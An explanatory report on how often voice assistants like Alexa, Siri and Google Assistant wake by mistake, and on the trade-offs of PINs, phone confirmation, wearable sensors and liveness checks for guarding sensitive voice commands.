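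Just under 3 per cent of the recordings, 150 in all, woke the device, so a phrase that fools a device in one synthetic voice will usually fail in a human one. Single words such as "commuter" and "gecko" tended to work better than longer phrases. According to the paper, 35 phrases woke the device at least once and 41 never did, which leaves 13 of the original 89 unexplained.

The 76 people caused about two false wakes each on average, but 22 caused none and some caused as many as eight. If everyone had been equally likely to wake the device, only about ten or eleven people would have caused none. Age, sex, first language, speaking speed and recording quality did not explain the differences between people.

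Siegert concluded that a more varied pitch made false wakes more likely, which surprised him because people tend to assume that flat speech suits machines. The evidence is mixed because the spread in pitch range was smallest among people who caused no false wakes, but larger among those who caused one or two than among those who caused three or more. His participants also recorded isolated phrases, so the test doesn't show what happens when the same words run together in conversation.

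*FakeWake* (2021) used software to generate sound-alikes, and found 965 "fuzzy words" that woke eight popular English and Chinese smart speakers. The researchers played the words in a synthetic voice in a quiet room, only 20 centimetres from the device. Like the 89 words in *LeakyPick*, they show that many triggers exist, but not how often people say them near a smart speaker.

### From television to a living room

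A false-wake rate measured on continuous television depends on how much speech the test includes. The Invoke's 54 triggers in just over a million words amount to between 0.26 and 0.51 false wakes per 10,000 words, depending on how many of them recurred in the second run. If a family spoke 20,000 words a day near a device with the same error rate, the device would wake by mistake once every day or two, compared with five to ten times in a day of non-stop television. Four hours of television a day would add roughly one more false wake per day.

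Even a count of false wakes per word of television may not apply to a home. Actors read from scripts and usually speak clearly, whereas a child may shout from another room while the dishwasher runs. The Boston results suggest that unclear speech causes more false wakes, so an assistant could wake by mistake more often per word in a home than in a television test. Families also repeat the names they use often. "Hey Jerry" passed as "Hey Siri" on both the HomePod and Apple's server, which matters little to most owners but could cause false wakes every day for a family with a son called Jerry.

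Live broadcasts may cause fewer problems than the recordings in these tests. Amazon stores acoustic fingerprints, compact descriptions of particular sounds, so that an Echo can recognise an advertisement and stay silent. Schönherr and colleagues found that a first-generation Echo could hold 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones each week. If many Echoes detect "Alexa" in the same broadcast simultaneously, Amazon can also recognise the shared sound and tell the devices to stop. A Netflix episode played in one laboratory would not produce these simultaneous detections. Fingerprinting is imperfect, though, because the researchers also found matches to advertisements that were not in the database.

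### No enrolled voices

Schönherr and colleagues did not use voice profiles in their experiments. Dubois and colleagues reset every smart speaker to its factory settings and created new accounts, partly to prevent old profiles from affecting the results. Neither they nor Siegert describe enrolling any voices. The studies therefore measure wake-word detection and provide almost no evidence about speaker verification.

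On a smart speaker, enrolling somebody would probably have changed the counts very little, because the device is supposed to wake for guests.

A phone that checks its owner's voice should wake to television far less often than one that doesn't. Apple's 2018 figure of one false wake a month, from a test that included the voice check, is consistent with this. The HomePod results correspond to more false wakes in a month of continuous audio, with a lowest estimate of about ten from the German laboratory and more than 100 in Boston. But Apple used different recordings and a different device, so the voice check may account for only part of the gap.

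*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* reports that Apple's and Google's voice checks make it harder to wake their devices with synthetic speech that sounds like the wake phrase. A direct test would play the same programmes to the same phone with the voice check on and then off. It would also need recordings of the owner's conversations, since the check is least useful when the owner says something that sounds like the wake phrase.

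### Newer evidence

No count of mistaken activations from 2024 to 2026 appears to be comparable to those in the 2020 studies. The old figures may now be too high, because companies have improved their detectors and their second checks. They could be too low for some devices, because Apple has shortened "Hey Siri" to "Siri" and Alexa+ can accept follow-up requests without a wake word. Those follow-up requests create a type of mistake that the earlier tests did not cover.

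In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) call false wakes "a persistent challenge". The three Samsung researchers used 3,667 recorded interactions from a commercial assistant, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,309 (36 per cent) as unintentional. This share is not a false-wake rate, because they do not say how many hours of listening produced the recordings.

Researchers tested a filter that runs after the assistant has transcribed a request. A language model uses the words, the sound and the situation to estimate how likely it is that the request was accidental, and cancels it if the estimate is high enough. The researchers then added a record of earlier mistakes. If a user says "stop" or ignores an answer, the software treats that as a hint that the activation was accidental and stores a description of the circumstances.

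| Filter | Confidence needed to cancel | Unintended activations let through | Difficult genuine requests cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.85 | 44.7% | 21.0% |
| With memory | 0.85 | 56.8% | 6.8% |
| Without memory | 0.90 | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| With memory | 0.90 | 59.3% | 6.5% |

The "difficult" requests have background noise, unclear pronunciation or similar problems. At the lower setting, the memory kept many genuine requests from being rejected but let more accidental ones through. At the higher setting, it reduced both kinds of error, but nearly six in ten unintended activations still got through. These results also somewhat overstate the memory's performance, because the test included some of the interactions Saraswat and colleagues had used to build it.

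The filter acts after the recording and transcription, so it can prevent an unwanted answer but not the unwanted recording.

Google issued fixes for accidental activations in June and October 2026. The fixes suggest that the problem still affects current devices, but they do not show how often it occurs.

### Lawsuits over accidental recordings

False wakes became a bigger privacy concern in the summer of 2019, when the press reported that people working for the assistants' makers were listening to customers' recordings to transcribe them. Some recordings contained private and intimate conversations. Many of the companies paused the practice, according to Schönherr and colleagues.

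In *Lopez v. Apple*, a class action in a federal court in California, owners of Apple devices alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after waking by mistake and that Apple had disclosed them to outsiders. Apple agreed at the end of 2024 to pay $95 million to settle the case. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims in *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no trial established how many recordings the assistants had made by accident.

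Dubois and colleagues point out that a false wake can record a guest who never accepted the speaker's privacy policy, a legal problem that a settlement with owners does not remove.

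## What can guard sensitive commands at a tolerable cost to users?

An assistant can match the proof it requires to the risk of the request. It can do harmless things for anyone, use the voice to choose whose music or calendar to open, and require an extra check only before it makes a payment, sends a message or unlocks a door. How well this protects the owner depends on the check. A spoken PIN is quick, but everyone in the room can hear it. Confirmation on a phone is much harder to get around, but the owner has to pick up the phone. Sensors in earbuds or glasses could require less effort, though no major assistant appears to use them for this.

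### From the lights to the front door

Suppose John asks a smart speaker to turn on the lights while Mary is visiting. The speaker does it without checking who spoke. When he asks what is on his calendar, the speaker compares his voice with the household's voice profiles and reads out his appointments if it finds a match. When he asks it to unlock the front door for a delivery, it requires a PIN or approval from his phone. If the speaker mistook Mary's voice for John's, she could hear his calendar but would still need his PIN or phone to unlock the door.

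Google offers a similar choice to companies that connect their devices to its assistant. A device can act at once, ask for a yes or no, or ask for a PIN. According to Google's *Secondary user verification*, a product can pass certification only if it requires a PIN before it unlocks a door, opens a garage or window, disarms an alarm, or switches a camera on or off. The yes-or-no question doesn't identify the speaker, since anyone can say "yes". It can catch a misheard command, but Google does not recommend it for security devices.

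In the earlier worked example, the strictest threshold refuses seven of an owner's 20 daily requests and still accepts about one stranger in 1,000. An assistant could instead use the loosest threshold, which refuses the owner once every five or six days, and ask for a four-digit PIN before the one sensitive request of the day. The owner would then say one PIN a day instead of being refused seven times. A stranger with three guesses at the PIN would succeed about three times in 10,000, even if the voice check accepted everyone. The loose check with a PIN is therefore easier for the owner and safer against strangers than the strict check alone.

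That calculation assumes that nobody has overheard the PIN. Other checks have different gaps:

| Check | Stops | Misses | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | People who don't know it, and most accidental commands | Anyone who has heard it | Remember a code and say it aloud |
| Confirmation on a phone | Guests, recordings and cloned voices | Anyone holding the unlocked phone, and owners who approve without reading | Pick up the phone |
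| Trusted device nearby | Requests made while the owner is out | Guests while the owner is at home | Keep the device close |
| Wearable sensor | Speech that did not come from the wearer | In some designs, another person wearing it | Wear it and keep it charged |
| Detection of recordings and synthetic speech | Playback and some clones | Living people, including relatives | Usually nothing |

### A code that everyone can hear

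Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* describes a customer ordering a ride to the Space Needle in Seattle. The skill gives the price and journey time and asks whether to book. When she agrees, Alexa asks for her profile PIN, and she says it. Alexa handles the check itself and sends the ride-hailing skill only whether it succeeded. The check also requires Alexa to recognise her voice, so the correct PIN may not be enough if she is hoarse. Too many failed attempts lock this confirmation method.

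Some locks rely on the PIN alone. Kwikset tells owners in *How to Enable Google Assistant* to choose a four-digit code for unlocking by voice, and warns that two wrong attempts will disable the feature. Somebody guessing at random would have a one in 5,000 chance of finding the code in two attempts. A babysitter who has heard the owner unlock the door once would already know it. Adding a voice match would usually stop the babysitter, but perhaps not a brother who sounds like the owner and has also heard the code.

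Users know that other people can overhear a code. Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz (2021), in *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants*, interviewed 16 Alexa users, nearly all in Germany and Austria. They showed each person four scenes: sending money at a dinner party, paying a bill on the sofa with a partner, unlocking the door with arms full of shopping, and checking bank transactions with hands dirty from gardening. The interviewees worried most about people within earshot. One expected children to pick up the code "like a sponge". Some would have gone into another room to say it, which loses much of the convenience of asking aloud.

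Another interviewee predicted that people would use their debit card PIN to open the front door. A guest who overheard the code would then also know the PIN for the owner's card. Changing the code regularly limits the damage but gives the owner more to remember.

Several of the interviewees pointed out that nobody says their code in casual conversation, so a spoken code, unlike a voice match, stops commands that the assistant picks up by mistake. If a smart speaker mistakes "a letter" for its wake word and treats the rest of the owner's sentence as a command, a request for a PIN gives the owner a chance to notice.

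### Picking up the phone

If users confirm sensitive commands on their phones, they don't have to say a secret, such as a PIN, where others can hear it. An attacker could use a cloned voice to give a HomePod a command, but would also need the owner's iPhone to tap the confirmation notification. If the notification shows the request, the owner can also check whether the assistant heard it correctly.

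If people get too many of these notifications, they may grow used to them and stop paying proper attention. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) made this objection in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* to an earlier scheme that asked users to review each suspicious command.

The larger drawback is that needing the phone makes the assistant seem pointless. One person interviewed by Ponticello and colleagues said that involving another device was "defeating the point of the Alexa", since you might as well do the whole task on the phone. In *why do I need to authenticate on my iPhone*, a post on Apple's support forum, the HomePod owner Fisherofmen58 (2024) complained about having to do so to add something to a shopping list, but could just about see the need for it with a door. Another user replied that the list counts as personal and that the HomePod had probably not recognised the owner's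 voice.

If that explanation is right, a false reject led to a request for confirmation. This is better than a refusal because the owner can still finish the task, but it also means that a poor voice check causes unnecessary prompts.

### A phone or key nearby

A phone can also confirm a request without the owner touching it. *Authentication methods for voice services on smart speakers* (Renz, Neff and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial system from Futurae that works with Alexa and Google Assistant. When somebody makes a sensitive request, the owner's phone automatically plays a short sound. If the smart speaker detects the right sound, it carries out the request.

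Checking that a user's phone is near the smart speaker protects an empty house against somebody shouting through a window, but it does not establish who spoke. If John's phone is charging in the kitchen near the speaker, Mary's commands will pass the check too, unless the assistant also checks her voice.

An electronic key fob can serve the same purpose. Google suggests that a door could ask for a PIN only when the owner's fob is not beside it. An owner carrying the fob would then not need to say a PIN, but anyone who stole the fob could also open the door without one.

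Ponticello and colleagues describe a more precise research design by Blue and others, which uses the phone as a second microphone. The system compares the directions from which the sound arrives to determine whether the speaker is closer to the phone or to the assistant, and accepts only commands spoken near the phone. That would exclude Mary at the other end of the kitchen, but only if John keeps the phone on him at home.

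### Sensors that feel the wearer speak

VAuth, a system built by Feng and colleagues, uses a small motion sensor in a pair of glasses, an earbud or a necklace to pick up the vibrations of the owner's speech through the skin. When the assistant detects its wake word, VAuth lines up those vibrations with the microphone recording and cuts both into short segments. It discards any sound without a matching vibration, including segments in which the spacing of the vocal cord pulses differs too much between the two signals. If the remaining sound matches the vibrations closely enough, the assistant carries out the command.

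VAuth needs no voice profile, so a cold or an ageing voice shouldn't affect it. It also checks the whole command, so unlike the devices in the living-room tests, it would reject a command that the owner started and someone else finished. It would not block sound-alike phrases spoken by the owner, because the wearer did say them.

Eighteen people tested VAuth with 30 commands each, in all three wearable positions. When they stood still, it correctly matched more than 97 per cent of their commands on average. It was much less accurate for two people when they wore the necklace, because they spoke softly. Jogging did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because people spoke louder.

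VAuth's false-match rate of 0.09 per cent measures how often it matched the wrong speech while the owner was talking. The researchers compared the vibrations from one command with the recording of a different command by the same person, so the figure is not the rate at which VAuth accepted strangers. When the owner was silent, VAuth matched nothing, and even a very loud noise had to come from within 30 centimetres to shake the sensor.

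A failure rate of just under 3 per cent would cause about four failures a week for somebody who makes 20 requests a day. If the assistant used VAuth only for sensitive requests, an owner who made one a week would have one or two failures a year.

Later researchers tried to avoid special hardware. *WearID* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) used the motion sensors in two ordinary smartwatches, which can pick up airborne sound from up to about 25 centimetres away. In tests with ten participants and no attacks, the system recognised up to 99.8 per cent of genuine commands. But participants had to hold the watch up to their mouths, which is awkward for someone who is carrying something.

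In another, difficult test, the absent owner was talking near the watch while an impostor spoke to the assistant. With the better watch, a threshold that let through 5 per cent of impostors accepted 95 to 98 per cent of the owner's commands. When the impostor used the owner's voice, a threshold that let through 10 per cent of attacks accepted only 91 to 93 per cent of the owner's commands. An owner who is out will often be silent, so these figures probably overstate the danger.

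VAuth cannot tell whether its owner or somebody else is wearing it. *Eve Said Yes* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) added a check on the wearer, based on how each person's skull and tissue carry the voice. It reports an overall accuracy of 95.5 per cent for its system, AirBone, in tests with 31 people. Recognising newly enrolled wearers was harder, with an equal error rate of 7 per cent at best, and that check needed eight seconds of speech, while a command such as "Unlock the front door" takes about two.

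None of these designs appears to have reached a consumer assistant. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) offers some reasons. Earlier methods for recognising the wearer of an earbud were often sensitive to its position, to movement and to noise, and most were not designed to work in real time. Hardware is not the main obstacle, since Huang and colleagues note that Apple's AirPods already contain a motion sensor, which improves the sound of calls.

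Demand for VAuth is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues surveyed 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, and 70 per cent were willing to wear at least one version of it. But the researchers had just described the possible attacks to them. Before that, 86 per cent had thought voice assistants were secure, so most would probably not have looked for such a product.

### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

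Liveness detection tests whether speech comes from a living person rather than a recording or speech software. It could make a voice match much more useful for sensitive requests without any effort from the owner. Wang and colleagues describe methods that detect a loudspeaker's magnetic field or use reflected sound to detect a moving mouth. These methods need a phone held close to the mouth or loudspeaker, so they don't suit a smart speaker across the kitchen.

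Renz and colleagues mention Speaker-Sonar, a research system for smart speakers that uses inaudible sound to track where the user is, then checks whether the command came from that direction. A recording played from a hacked television would come from the wrong direction.

Even a perfect liveness test would accept the owner's sister, because she is a live speaker. The test would therefore have to work alongside the voice check, and each rejects some genuine requests. If the voice check rejects the owner 5 per cent of the time and the liveness test rejects 3 per cent of the remaining requests, the owner fails nearly 8 per cent of the time. That is a reason to require the liveness test for payments and locks but not for timers.

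### What people say they prefer

Renz, Baldauf and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, It's Me!*, asked 696 people, most of them outside Germany in countries including Britain and the United States, to rank five security checks for banking through a smart speaker. Respondents ranked pressing a button in a phone app first, followed by a spoken PIN, a one-time code read aloud from an app, a bank card reader and, last, voice recognition. The order was the same for checking a balance and transferring money.

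Only 42 per cent of respondents could imagine checking an account balance by voice, and only 22 per cent could imagine transferring money. Asked what mattered most in an identity check, 63 per cent chose security and 2 per cent chose the time it takes. These answers may not predict behaviour, because someone who sincerely puts security first may still turn off a PIN after a week of repeating it.

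In the later study by Renz and colleagues, 18 people in Switzerland tried the methods with a pretend bank on a Google smart speaker. The automatic phone sound replaced the card reader. The table compares the participants' rankings with those from the survey, converted to average scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Method | Security: survey | Security: after trying it | Ease of use: survey | Ease of use: after trying it |
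|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button in a phone app | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| One-time code read aloud | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Spoken PIN | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Voice recognition | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Card reader | 3.4 | not tested | 1.9 | not tested |
| Automatic phone sound | not tested | 2.2 | not tested | 3.7 |

Voice recognition rose from third place for ease of use to joint first, while the spoken PIN lost its lead. The PIN fell partly because an easy method replaced the clumsy card reader on the list. Since these are rankings, that change lowers the combined score of the other methods even if nobody has changed their mind about them, yet voice recognition still gained points.

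But the laboratory study only simulated voice recognition. The system checked that participants repeated the right word and ignored their voices, so it could never refuse someone for sounding hoarse. A real check would have annoyed some participants by refusing them. The participants were also acquaintances of the researchers, and were not the same people who took the survey.

Participants rated the phone sound worst for security, even though an impostor would need the owner's phone nearby to pass. Several found it strange, and one felt secure only when entering a code. People may therefore distrust the checks that take the least effort, regardless of how well those checks protect them.

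Most of the people Ponticello and colleagues interviewed preferred voice recognition, which seems to contradict the survey. But they wanted a version that worked reliably and could reject recordings, and they complained about the one they had. The survey respondents may have been judging the technology as they knew it. *Tell me, how do you know it's me?*, another study of smart speaker apps, found that the most popular combination was a PIN with voice recognition, the combination Amazon's PIN check uses.

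None of these studies followed people at home for months to see which checks they left turned on. Most interviewees and survey respondents were young and comfortable with technology. The samples probably under-represented older people and people with disabilities, who may depend more on voice control.

### Requests that only look harmless

Tiered checks don't protect users when they are switched off, and both developers and owners have reasons to switch them off. Amazon lets each developer decide whether a PIN is mandatory or optional. In Amazon's sample code for the optional version, the skill completes the request without a PIN if the customer has not turned on the PIN for that skill. Google's certification rule is stricter, but it covers smart-home devices, not calendars or shopping.

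Owners may object to a check even where they have the most to lose. In *Homepod mini and personal device*, a post on Apple's forum, the owner of a smart lock asked how to stop the HomePod from requiring confirmation on an iPhone before unlocking the door. One post doesn't show how common this objection is, but it illustrates a dilemma for companies. If they let owners turn off a check, it may not be there when it matters, but if they don't, owners may stop using the feature.

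A harder problem is deciding which requests are sensitive. Wang and colleagues give the example of somebody asking an assistant when to pick up a son from daycare. The answer would tell a stranger where a child will be and when, even though the request moves no money and opens no door. Kwikset's instructions require a PIN to unlock a door, but show none for asking whether it is locked. If none is needed, a burglar could find out that the door is unlocked and enter without the PIN.

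Companies have made odd choices about which commands to guard. iMore's *How to set up HomePod for a multiple-person household*, an undated guide that seems to predate voice recognition on the HomePod, warned that anyone could hear the owner's new text messages and calendar once Personal Requests was on. Owners could require confirmation on an iPhone, but only for notes. Apple now requires voice recognition for Personal Requests, so a guest's voice has to pass as the owner's.

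Asking users which commands need extra checks may not help much. Several people interviewed by Ponticello and colleagues wanted no code for checking their bank transactions, although most wanted proof of identity before a payment. But once a guest learns a balance, the disclosure can't be undone. Loose matching with step-up checks is therefore justified only if the checks also cover answers that reveal private information, which means interrupting users more often.

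Ponticello and colleagues suggest a "guard mode" that owners turn on when they go out or go to bed. To reduce the number of strong checks, the assistant would require strong proof of identity only once, when the owner returns or gets up, and then go back to lighter checks. Some interviewees also proposed limiting bank transfers to a device in the study. Both ideas would protect an empty house or a child's bedroom. If the owner were hosting a dinner party with guard mode off, the assistant would still depend on its ordinary checks to keep a guest from hearing the calendar.
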